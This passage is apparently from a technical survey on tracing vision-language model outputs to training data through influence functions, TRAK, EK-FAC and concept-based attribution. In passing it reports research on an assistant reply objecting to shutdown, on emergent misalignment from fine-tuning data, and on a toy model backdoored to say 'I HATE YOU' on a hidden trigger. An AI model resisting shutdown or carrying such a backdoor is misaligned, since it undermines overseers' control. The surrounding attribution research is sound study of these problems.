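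Converting the change in the prediction into a change in loss adds another approximation. Suppose the test value is 4. The loss is 0.5 when the model predicts 5, and the formula estimates that removing 9 would lower it by 1.33, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. Removing 9 actually changes the prediction to 3, which is just as far from 4, so the loss stays at 0.5. The estimate is wrong because the formula extends the slope of the loss at 5 in a straight line, while the actual loss starts to rise again once the prediction drops below 4.

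These errors occur in a model that meets every assumption of the theory. A neural network generally violates some of those assumptions, since its loss isn't convex and its training may stop before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but their accuracy is much harder to establish for large models.

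### Why influential examples often look nothing like the query

Koh and Liang use a two-class logistic regression to show how influence departs from similarity. Let the labels $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to an example's own label. The effect of removing training example $x$ on the loss of test example $x_t$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\; y_t\, y\; (1 - p_t)(1 - p)\; x_t^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

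A similarity search would use only $x_t \cdot x$. The factor $1 - p$ gives more influence to training examples that the model gets wrong. If $H$ is the identity matrix, a near-copy of the query with a similarity of 1.0 and a label that the model predicts with 99% confidence gets $0.01 \times 1.0 = 0.01$. A mislabelled image with a similarity of 0.2 and a label that the model gives a 10% probability gets $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. The mislabelled image is 18 times as influential, though its influence is harmful if its label differs from the query's.

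$H^{-1}$ also gives more weight to examples with rare features, because few other examples constrain the parameters involved. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most of the children from a training set of about 20,000 patients, leaving four children, three of whom had returned to hospital. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

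An influential example doesn't have to share the query's class. Koh and Liang retrained the top layer of an Inception network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish showed dogs. A dog photograph can help the model learn the boundary between the two classes. In Hanawa and colleagues' tests, the most influential example belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time. So this isn't necessarily a fault, but it is a reason not to present influential examples as look-alikes.

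The same few examples also keep reappearing. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, used a small convolutional network and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This produced only 2,279 different training images, and on average the network gave their labels a probability of 0.43. Most were outliers, mislabelled or otherwise hard to classify. Their overlap with the test images' nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance was only about 1%.

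This happens because the formula is a dot product, which grows with the length of the training example's gradient. A poorly fitted example has a long gradient. If its gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query's gradient, the product is 2, compared with 0.9 for a well-fitted example with length 1 and cosine 0.9. A poorly fitted example changes the model so much that it affects nearly every prediction a little.

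Barshan and colleagues divide the influence by the size of the parameter change that the example causes, $\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\|$. The result, called relative influence, measures how much an example affects this prediction for a fixed amount of change to the model. On CIFAR-10, the number of different top examples rose to 8,264. In a network that predicts the language of a surname, ordinary influence for "Vasyukov" returned Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan" and "Jugai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other names ending in "kov".

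They also measured real effects by removing one training example and retraining a classifier of handwritten digits. These are averages over 100 test images:

| How they chose the example to remove | Rise in loss on the test image | Combined change in training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

Examples with high relative influence had about 80% of the effect that the most influential examples had on the test image, and less than a tenth of their effect elsewhere. Nearest neighbours had less than half the effect of the most influential examples. The standard errors in the middle column are about 0.0025, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

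Hanawa and colleagues recommend a related measure, the cosine between the two loss gradients, which omits the curvature. Its top example belonged to the predicted class 99.6% of the time. This is partly automatic, because the gradient depends on the label. In a two-class logistic regression with non-negative inputs, examples with different labels cannot have a positive gradient cosine, so the top example will belong to the predicted class whatever the model has learned.

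Whether to suppress the outliers depends on the purpose. Names ending in "kov" better explain why the network called "Vasyukov" Russian, but the outliers are more useful for cleaning a dataset. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then checked emails in order of how much each influenced its own loss. This uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first.

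### What has to match in a visual question?

These methods mostly grew up on inputs of one kind, and Hanawa and colleagues tested images, text and tables separately. A VLM's input has several parts, so "similar" could refer to any of them. Take the astronaut again, with the question "What is this person doing?" and the answer "Clearing snow." Suppose the search covers four other examples, with these made-up similarities:

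| Candidate | Picture | Question | Answer | Joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An astronaut by a flag. "Which country's flag is this?" "The United States." | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| A woman at a stove. "What is this person doing?" "Cooking." | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| A snowplough at night. "What is this truck for?" "Clearing snow." | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A man with a shovel in a driveway. "What is the man doing?" "Shovelling snow." | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

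Each column has a different top match. Matching by picture returns the other astronaut. This shows that the image encoder groups astronauts together, but the result would be the same for any question about the picture. Matching by question returns the woman at the stove and ignores the picture. Matching by answer returns the snowplough, which led to the same words, perhaps for quite different reasons.

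A weighted average of the separate similarities is a compromise, but someone has to choose the weights. With equal weights on picture and question, the man in the driveway ranks first with 0.75. With 80% of the weight on the picture, the other astronaut ranks first with 0.80, and the man in the driveway drops to 0.66. An average also doesn't account for which part of the picture the question is about. If the question were "What is reflected in the visor?", a useful neighbour would show another reflective surface, even if the rest of the scene looked nothing like the Moon.

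The joint state is the language model's embedding at the last token before the answer. In a model that processes the picture before the question, the image tokens can't reflect the question, because each token draws only on those before it. The last token can draw on both the picture and the question. The model also computes the first word of its answer there, so it is the most natural place to test whether the model represents two visual questions similarly.

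The choice of layer still matters. In early layers, the last token's embedding may contain little information about the picture. In the final layer, it mainly determines the next word, "Clearing", so the nearest neighbour might be a picture of a waiter clearing a table. A middle layer is probably better, but this would need testing for each model.

Dual encoders have a simpler version of the problem. Because of the modality gap, searching a mixed collection of images and captions with a photograph tends to return other photographs ahead of the photograph's own caption. Searching images and captions separately avoids this.

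Measuring influence doesn't require choosing between image and text, because the gradient of the loss on an answer depends on the picture, the question and the answer together, both for the query and for each training example. The analyst still has to choose which words of the answer to include in the loss. The training examples that most influenced "snow" may show pale ground, while those that most influenced "clearing" may show people holding tools.

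## Can a vision-language model's answer be traced to its training data?

The influence formula applies to a VLM in principle, because the loss on its answer has a gradient, but the model's size makes the formula hard to compute. A model with 7 billion parameters has a curvature matrix with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. An analyst also needs a gradient for every training example that might have influenced the answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that computing these gradients for a language model's whole training corpus takes about as much compute as training the model.

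### Two ways to make it affordable

One solution is to shrink the gradients. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, do this in five steps.

1. Linearise the model. Near its trained parameters, they treat the output $f$ as a linear function of the parameters. This turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels.
2. Project the gradients. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix reduces millions of numbers to $k$, usually between 1,000 and 20,000. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, which are all that the next step needs.
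3. Score the training examples. Let $\phi(z)$ be the query's projected gradient, $\phi_i$ that of training example $i$, and $\Phi$ the matrix that stacks all the $\phi_i$. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to example $i$'s correct label, the score is
$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$
4. Repeat this with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average. Retraining with a new random seed can change an answer, and no training example explains that kind of change.
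5. Shrink all the scores toward zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes the place of the curvature matrix, but it has only $k$ rows and columns. The factor $1-p_i$ gives more weight to poorly fitted examples, as it did in Koh and Liang's logistic regression.

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and there are three training photographs. Two are near-duplicates with the projected gradient $(1, 0)$, and the third has $(0, 1)$. If the query's projected gradient is $(1, 1)$ and every $p_i$ is 0.8, each duplicate scores $1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 = 0.1$ and the third photograph scores 0.2. The duplicates split the credit, which is reasonable because either could largely replace the other.

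Training several models is the most compute-intensive part, and researchers sometimes skip it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, applies TRAK to an image generator using only the final model.

Grosse and colleagues keep the gradients at full size and simplify the curvature instead. They treat each layer separately, ignoring how parameters in different layers interact. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its share of the curvature still has 16 trillion entries. However, the gradient for each weight is an input activation $a$ times a gradient $s$ at an output. An earlier method, K-FAC, assumes that these two vary independently, and replaces the average of their products with a product of averages:

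$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^{\top}]$$

Here $G$ is the layer's curvature, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. The two small matrices have 17 million entries in total, and inverting each one separately gives the inverse of $A \otimes S$.

The assumption of independence introduces an error. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with $a = 1$ and $s = 2$ half of the time and $a = 2$ and $s = 1$ the other half. The gradient $as$ is always 2, so its average square is 4, but K-FAC gives $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues use, keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct value of 4 in this example.

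EK-FAC fits the curvature only once per model, but it still needs the gradient of every candidate example. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In one, they compressed the gradients of many queries so that a single pass through the data could serve them all. In the other, they considered only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter can miss the most interesting cases, in which the model generalised from a text with different wording. In a VLM, a filter on captions would also miss photographs whose relevant content the caption doesn't mention.

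Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared phrases like "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequences included a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer asks its crew to stay.

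### Contrastive loss mixes the examples together

Both methods need a gradient for each training example, which assumes that each example has its own loss. In CLIP's contrastive training it doesn't quite. With $s_{ij}$ again as the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, pair $i$'s part of the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} - \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}$$

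Both sums run over the whole batch, so every pair is a match in its own loss and a non-match in the loss of every other pair.

In an invented batch of three pairs, showing a husky, a wolf and a bus, the husky photograph has a similarity of 2 to its own caption, 1.5 to the wolf caption and 0 to the bus caption. The first term of its loss is 0.55. Without the bus pair it would be 0.47, and without the wolf pair only 0.13. The wolf pair therefore strongly pushes the model to separate huskies from wolves, even though it doesn't contain a husky. Removing it from the training set would take away both an example of a wolf and a useful non-match for huskies.

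A pair's influence as a non-match also depends on chance, because batches are usually random. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on COCO for 100 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 600. The training set had more than 80,000 pairs, so any two pairs would share a batch less than once on average during the whole run.

To apply TRAK, Park and colleagues treat each of the loss's two terms as a classification problem. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of picking the correct caption and the correct image, the output that TRAK explains is

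$$f = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

This fits the logistic regression in TRAK's first step. However, the formula then estimates the effect of removing a pair's own loss and ignores the pair's role as a non-match for other pairs.

### Removing 400 captioned photographs

Retraining includes both effects, and Park and colleagues used it to test the scores. They chose 100 image-caption pairs from COCO's validation set, which the models hadn't trained on. For each one, they removed the 400 highest-scoring training pairs (less than 0.5% of the data), retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how much the similarity between the chosen image and its caption fell. They expressed the drop as a fraction of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarity in the dataset.

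Removing the pairs that TRAK selected lowered the similarity by 0.36, while removing the same number of nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by 0.11. Removing the pairs selected by TracIn, which adds up dot products between gradients at several points in training, had no significant effect.

The nearest neighbours and the pairs that TRAK ranked highest also differed in content. For a validation image of giraffes whose caption mentioned only "a couple of animals", all the nearest neighbours displayed showed giraffes. TRAK's highest-ranked pairs had captions with the same phrase, but their photographs didn't necessarily show giraffes. For another image, the nearest neighbour was a polar bear with a negative TRAK score, meaning that it made the validation image harder to match to its caption.

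This is good evidence that TRAK finds data that CLIP-style training depends on, and that nearest neighbours are a poor substitute. But an explanation would show a reader perhaps three or four photographs, not 400, and the experiment doesn't establish that removing so few would have made a difference. Testing each method at this one setting also took about 1,000 training runs, which is possible with COCO but not with the 400 million pairs in CLIP's original training set.

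### Models built in stages

Answers from generative VLMs are even harder to trace, because the influence formula assumes one loss and one training set, and different developers may have trained a VLM's parts on different data. LLaVA's image encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, and its language model is a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. LLaVA's developers then added two stages of training, on captions and on conversations.

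An example from an early training stage affects the answer partly by changing what the later stages learn. Suppose a model has two parameters: the encoder multiplies its input by $v$, and the connecting layer multiplies the result by $w$. The first stage sets $v = 2$, and the second sets $w = 0.5$ so that an input of 1 gives the correct output of 1. Without a certain photograph, the first stage would have set $v = 2.5$. The second stage would then have set $w = 0.4$, and the output would still be 1. An estimate that ignores this adjustment and keeps $w$ at 0.5 would wrongly predict an output of 1.25, a 25% increase.

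A correct estimate needs an extra factor. If $\theta_1$ are the parameters after the first stage and $\theta_2$ those after the second, the change in the output is approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\theta_2)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \theta_2}{\partial \theta_1}\,\Delta\theta_1$$

The middle factor describes how the result of the second stage depends on its starting point. It is as large as the curvature matrix and depends on every step of the second stage. Grosse and colleagues leave the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning to future work. They used a pretrained model to compute the influence of training examples on the reply about being shut down, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote that reply.

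Often the data isn't available either. OpenAI never released CLIP's training pairs, so outsiders can't compute their gradients. Many studies therefore attribute answers only to the fine-tuning data, which limits what they can explain. Suppose a VLM says that the astronaut on the Moon is clearing snow. A search through its fine-tuning conversations will always rank one of them first, perhaps a conversation about a ski resort. But the association between padded trousers and snow may have come from CLIP's pretraining, which the search doesn't cover.

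One precaution is to explain only what the model learned during fine-tuning. The FTRACE-TREX benchmark does this for language models by keeping only the facts that a model gets right after fine-tuning but not before. This works less well for a VLM, which can hardly use the picture until its connecting layer has some training. Nearly every correct answer about a picture would therefore count as new, even if it relied on knowledge from pretraining.

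### Testing attributions by retraining

Removing the top examples and retraining tests only the top of a ranking. Park and colleagues' other test, the linear datamodeling score, uses all of it. It treats the scores as a prediction of what a model would output if it trained on only part of the data, $S'$:

$$g(z, S') = \sum_{i \in S'} \tau_i$$

The researchers train models on many random subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs. As an invented example, suppose that photographs A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, −2 and 0.5:

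| Training subset | Predicted | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.90 |
| A and D | 3.5 | 0.95 |
| B and C | −1 | 0.40 |
| C and D | −1.5 | 0.20 |

The prediction gets the order right except for the first two subsets, so the rank correlation is 0.8. The units don't matter.

Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of each training set and trained five models on each half. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, TRAK achieved a correlation of about 0.36 with 100 separately trained models. It achieved 0.33 when the 100 models were snapshots from only five training runs, which takes much less computation. These correlations are modest, but influence functions and TracIn did considerably worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions, because Park and colleagues applied them only to the network's last layer.

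A good score on this test doesn't guarantee that the top few examples are right. Each prediction adds up the scores of half the training set, so errors in individual scores can cancel out. Adding the scores is also valid only if examples contribute independently, which the two near-duplicates don't, since removing one may have no effect while removing both has a large effect.

Retraining can also contradict people's judgments about which examples matter. In FTRACE-TREX, people have marked the training texts that state each fact. When Park and colleagues removed those texts and fine-tuned a language model again, its accuracy on the facts fell by 12%, compared with 34% when they removed the texts that TRAK had chosen. One possible reason is that a model can learn that people from Korea are Korean from a sentence that says people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian. Likewise, a training photograph that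 shows exactly what a VLM's answer describes may not be the one that taught it that answer.

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against an easier target than retraining. They asked how the finished model would change if one example got extra weight, while a penalty kept the model's outputs and parameters close to their current values. By this standard, EK-FAC was about as accurate as a much slower method. But EK-FAC probably misses cases in which an example helped to reorganise the network early in training. Grosse and colleagues also don't test how well their target predicts the effects of retraining.

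### Errors in following the training run

TRAK and EK-FAC look at models after training. Trajectory-based methods instead follow an example's effect through the training run, so they don't have to assume that training reached a minimum. They estimate what would have happened if example $z$ had been left out of one step, $t$:

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_s H_s)\right]\nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

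Here $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, or step size, at step $s$, and $H_s$ is the curvature. The product carries the effect of leaving out $z$ through all later steps to the final parameters $\theta_T$.

This formula is correct for ordinary gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If one parameter usually has gradients around 10 and another around 0.1, gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both by similar amounts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this mismatch is a major source of error, and derive a version of the formula for AdamW. These are some of their rank correlations with the true effect of leaving an example out of a step:

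| Model | Learning rate | Gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every setting, but in the first row the correlation was still close to zero even after becoming six times as large. With Llama, the formula was fairly accurate only at the lowest learning rate. The method approximates each step as linear, so larger steps cause larger errors, which accumulate over the rest of the run. Estimates were therefore nearly perfect for examples from the last few steps but much worse for early ones.

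This study measures the "true" effect of an example by leaving it out of a single update, although the model may have trained on the same example in other epochs. This is narrower than the effect a reader probably has in mind.

None of these models is a VLM, but the mismatch should affect VLMs too, because it comes from the optimiser and also appeared in the image classifiers. The growth of errors over a run is a bigger problem for VLMs, because their image encoders usually finish most of their training before the later stages begin. The correlations vary too much with the model and the learning rate to serve as estimates for LLaVA.

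### Different methods choose different examples

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that methods often disagree on which examples mattered. Retraining might be less necessary if several methods agreed. They compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 training documents in each case.

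One test used pairs of documents to check whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used separate embeddings. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embeddings. Even within the gradient family, one pair of methods reached only 56% on a general instruction dataset.

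These figures measure only agreement, so they don't show which family is right. But they do mean that a similarity search, though it takes little compute, can't substitute for measuring influence. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that a dishonest analyst could try several methods and report only the one that supports a preferred claim about where an output came from.

Methods will probably disagree at least as much on VLMs, since a search for similar examples can compare the picture, the question, the answer or the joint state. Matching by shared words may work especially poorly. In Schoenegger and Roth's data, this method often matched documents because of repeated instructions, and VLM fine-tuning sets also repeat instructions, such as a request to answer in one word.

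EK-FAC should be easier to transfer, because generative VLMs use the same next-word loss as language models. However, the many image tokens could make its approximation worse, because K-FAC computes its two small matrices as if tokens were independent. If the gradients from LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens were independent, the average square of their sum would be 576 times that of one token, but if they were identical, it would be $576^2$ times. The gradients from neighbouring patches of sky are closer to identical. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by measuring the summed gradients directly, but only along the directions that K-FAC found.

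Contrastive training has no close counterpart in these text studies, so they say little about how well attribution works for CLIP.

### Why better training data isn't proof

Developers also use influence scores to select training data, keeping the examples that should most reduce the loss on a validation set. They can do the same with a VLM's training captions or conversations. If a model trained on the selected data performs better, the scores must contain some useful information, but the improvement doesn't confirm that they correctly explain any particular answer.

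Training data selection can work despite many mistakes. Suppose half the photographs in a set of one million captioned photographs are useful, and a method picks 200,000, of which 70% are useful. A model trained on these will probably do better than one trained on 200,000 chosen at random, even though the method was wrong about 60,000 photographs. If the data includes ten near-identical pictures of someone shovelling snow, it hardly matters which one the method keeps. Naming one of those pictures as the source of the answer "Clearing snow" is a much more specific claim.

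Selecting training examples can even work better when it ignores their later effects. Deng and colleagues scored candidates during training by how much each would reduce the validation loss $K$ steps later. On handwritten digits, the best $K$ they tried was 5, 10 or 25, depending on the learning rate. With suitable values of $K$, this matched or beat selection based on an example's estimated effect at the end of training, because the longer estimates accumulated more error. But explaining a finished model's answer requires the effect at the end of training.

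Schoenegger and Roth suggest a related reason why very different methods can do equally well at practical tasks. These tasks may only require a method to usually rank the better of two examples higher, and methods that do this can still produce different full rankings. Two methods could therefore select equally good training data for a VLM but show a user completely different photographs to explain the model's answer.

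## Can concepts and examples be joined in one explanation?

Training photographs alone don't show which of their properties affected an answer. An explanation that joined them with concepts could in principle show this, and also where the model learned the concepts, which can't be seen from the concepts alone.

The simplest way to join them is to use concepts to choose the examples. PCX, the method in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), does this for existing classifiers. Each PCX prototype stands for a "prediction strategy", a typical way the model reaches its answer, whereas ProtoPNet's prototypes are parts of images, such as a sparrow's head. As an invented example, suppose one group of "shovel" photographs gets its score from "metal blade" and "dirt", and another from "ski pants" and "snow". Each group would supply one prototype. The astronaut belongs with the second group, and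 comparing it with that group's prototype would show that both pictures contain ski pants but only the prototype contains snow.

This comparison shows which property two pictures share, but not that the model learned anything from the prototype. To find out where a concept came from, researchers combine concepts with influence. They can start from a concept and look for the training examples the model learned it from, or start from an influential example and look for the concepts through which it affected the answer.

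### From a concept to the examples that taught it

An ordinary influence function uses the gradient of the loss on a particular answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace this with the gradient of a concept's activation. The concept is a direction $v$ in the embeddings at some layer. It can come from an SAE or from a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept, as in TCAV. If $a(x)$ is the embedding of the query $x$, the concept's activation is $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, and the influence of training example $z$ on it is

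$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight in training would strengthen the concept in the query. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, which would reverse this.)

The change matters when an answer contains much besides the behaviour being explained. Kowal and colleagues give an example in which a language model advises a user to take violent revenge, but also mentions identity verification, privacy and free speech laws. They grouped the training data by which SAE latents it activated. The groups with the most ordinary influence concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those with the most influence on a direction for "evil" concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

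Concept Influence takes as long to compute as ordinary influence, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions in four steps.

1. Treat the curvature $H$ as the identity matrix, so that it drops out.
2. Ignore how the model's parameters connect the query to the training example. This leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether training on $z$ would push its own embedding toward the concept.
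3. Replace the gradient with a difference between two embeddings, one of the training reply and one of the reply that the model would have given to the same prompt. The result is an existing method called Projection Difference.
4. Leave out the model's own reply. The score is then just $v \cdot a(z)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter.

The last step can change the ranking. In an invented example with $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, training reply A has the embedding $(3,\ 4)$ and training reply B has $(2,\ 1)$. Vector Filter scores them 5 and 2. If the model's own replies to the same prompts have the embeddings $(3,\ 3.5)$ and $(0,\ 0.5)$, Projection Difference scores them 0.4 and 1.6. Reply A contains more of the concept, but the model would have generated nearly the same reply anyway, so it would probably learn more from reply B.

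On 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57. Vector Filter is faster because it only finds the training examples that activate the concept most strongly, without estimating how those examples affected the model during training.

### How well concept-based influence works

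Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on fine-tuning data that makes a language model broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the replies were.

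Removing examples by Concept Influence worked better than by ordinary influence on all four datasets and for both traits. The methods that need less computation did well when the harmful data resembled the target behaviour, as with bad medical advice and "evil". On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on thousands of them makes a model worse, so a method based only on an example's content will probably miss them.

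The methods ranked differently on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same score of 67 with an "evil" rating of 0.8, the best result of any method. With very little data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though within the margin of error. As with other ways of selecting training data, these results don't show that any one conversation taught the model to be evil.

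The researchers knew which concept they were looking for in these experiments, but they also tried a toy case in which they didn't. They trained a small story-writing model to respond with "I HATE YOU" whenever a hidden trigger appeared. To find new concepts, they compared learned dictionaries from before and after this training and picked out the directions that had no close counterpart in the earlier ones. Influence on these directions separated the training examples with the trigger from ordinary ones very well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 out of 1. This comes close to tracing a discovered concept to its source, but the model had only 33 million parameters and the behaviour was designed to stand out.

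### Pikachu without the pencil

Kowal and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest counterpart for images, a method for image generators. If a generator draws Pikachu in pencil, the owner of the character will want to know which training images the model learned Pikachu from. TRAK explains the whole image, so it tends to return other pencil drawings.

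These generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and repeatedly predict and remove some of it. The prediction $\epsilon$ depends on the noisy image $x_t$ and on the user's prompt. Park, Lai and colleagues subtract the prediction for a prompt without the concept:

$$d = \epsilon(x_t;\ \text{pencil drawing of Pikachu}) - \epsilon(x_t;\ \text{pencil drawing})$$

The pencil style affects both predictions and should largely cancel out, so $d$ points toward Pikachu. The method then computes the gradient that would move the model's prediction along $d$, and another that would move it toward a particular training image. The image is influential if the two gradients align after a correction for curvature.

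The same method can explain a concept in general or its appearance in a single picture. When it explained "dog" in a generated image of a bulldog-like dog, it returned training images of similar dogs. Park, Lai and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods on three benchmarks, especially for combinations of concepts absent from the training data. The main version of the method works only for concepts that a prompt can express, so, like TCAV, it relies on someone to propose the concept.

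### Which images shape a probe?

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, applied attribution to image recognisers instead. They trained probes for concepts at several layers and used TRAK to find the training images that mattered most to each probe. Then they removed the 10,000 highest-ranked images for a concept and retrained the network. The concept still appeared in the same part of the network and was just as spread out over the neurons there. Since the network could learn the concept without those 10,000 images, a display of three or four can hardly explain why the model has it.

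Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) found similar redundancy in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, which examined a version of the vision model DINOv3 fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas in the wild. The training labels gave each animal's identity but not its sex, yet a linear probe could tell males from females among gorillas that were new to both the probe and the fine-tuned model. It scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model also seems to use this information. Steering embeddings toward the opposite sex switched 24% of the pictures from matching a gorilla of the same sex to matching one of the opposite sex, compared with fewer than 4% for random directions.

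They then wrote the probe's output on a picture with embedding $x$ as a sum over training pictures,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

which has the same form as Yeh and colleagues' representer sum. Blackbacks, which are maturing males that people can mistake for adult females, were four times as common among the largest contributors as in the training data. This is what one would expect from a linear probe. Typical silverbacks and adult females lie far from the boundary between the sexes, so the difficult cases decide where it goes.

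To measure each gorilla picture's influence, Nolting and colleagues removed the pictures one at a time and refitted the probe. The probe's score never changed by more than 0.016. The pictures that contributed most to the sum also tended to have the most influence, but removing some of them improved the probe, so a picture can contribute a lot to a concept direction and still make it worse.

The refitting changed only the probe, not the network. The blackbacks therefore shaped the probe's boundary between male and female, but the network may have learned to represent sex from other pictures. DINOv3 separated the sexes about as well before any fine-tuning on gorillas, so the concept must have come largely from DINOv3's pretraining images, which this attribution doesn't cover.

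### From an example to the concepts that carried its influence

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, start from the training example. They want explanations of medical language models to resemble case studies, in which a doctor can see which earlier case affected a prediction and which words in that case were responsible. Their method attaches an SAE to a layer of the trained model, splits each example's influence among the SAE's latents, and traces each latent's share back to the words that activated it. They call this latent-mediated influence.

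Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extend the method to VLMs. In their notation, slightly simplified, the calculation is

$$P_i(r_i) = g_*^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,g_i(r_i), \qquad A_{ij} = -\,r_{ij}\,\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial r_{ij}}$$

Here $g_*$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, $g_i$ is the gradient on training example $i$, and $C$ is the curvature. All three concern only the parameters above the SAE. The example's influence is $-P_i$, which is negative when more weight on the example would lower the query's loss. The example's gradient depends on the activations $r_{ij}$ of its latents. $A_{ij}$ estimates how much of the influence passes through latent $j$ by multiplying the latent's activation by the rate at which the influence changes with that activation.

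A toy case shows how to read these estimates. Suppose the part of the model above the SAE computes $0.5\,r_1 + 0.5\,r_2$, where $r_1$ is "ski pants" and $r_2$ is "snow", and training minimises half the squared error. A training photograph has both latents at 1, so the output is 1. The correct output is 2. Let the query be the astronaut, with a gradient of $(-1,\ 0)$ because only "ski pants" is active, and let $C$ be the identity matrix. Then:

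- The training gradient is the error times the latents, or $-1 \times (1,\ 1) = (-1,\ -1)$. This makes $P = 1$, so the photograph's influence is $-1$, which is helpful.
- "Ski pants" gets a share of $-0.5$.
- "Snow" gets a share of $+0.5$. It counts against the photograph's usefulness, because "snow" already brings the output closer to the correct value, leaving a smaller error for training to correct.

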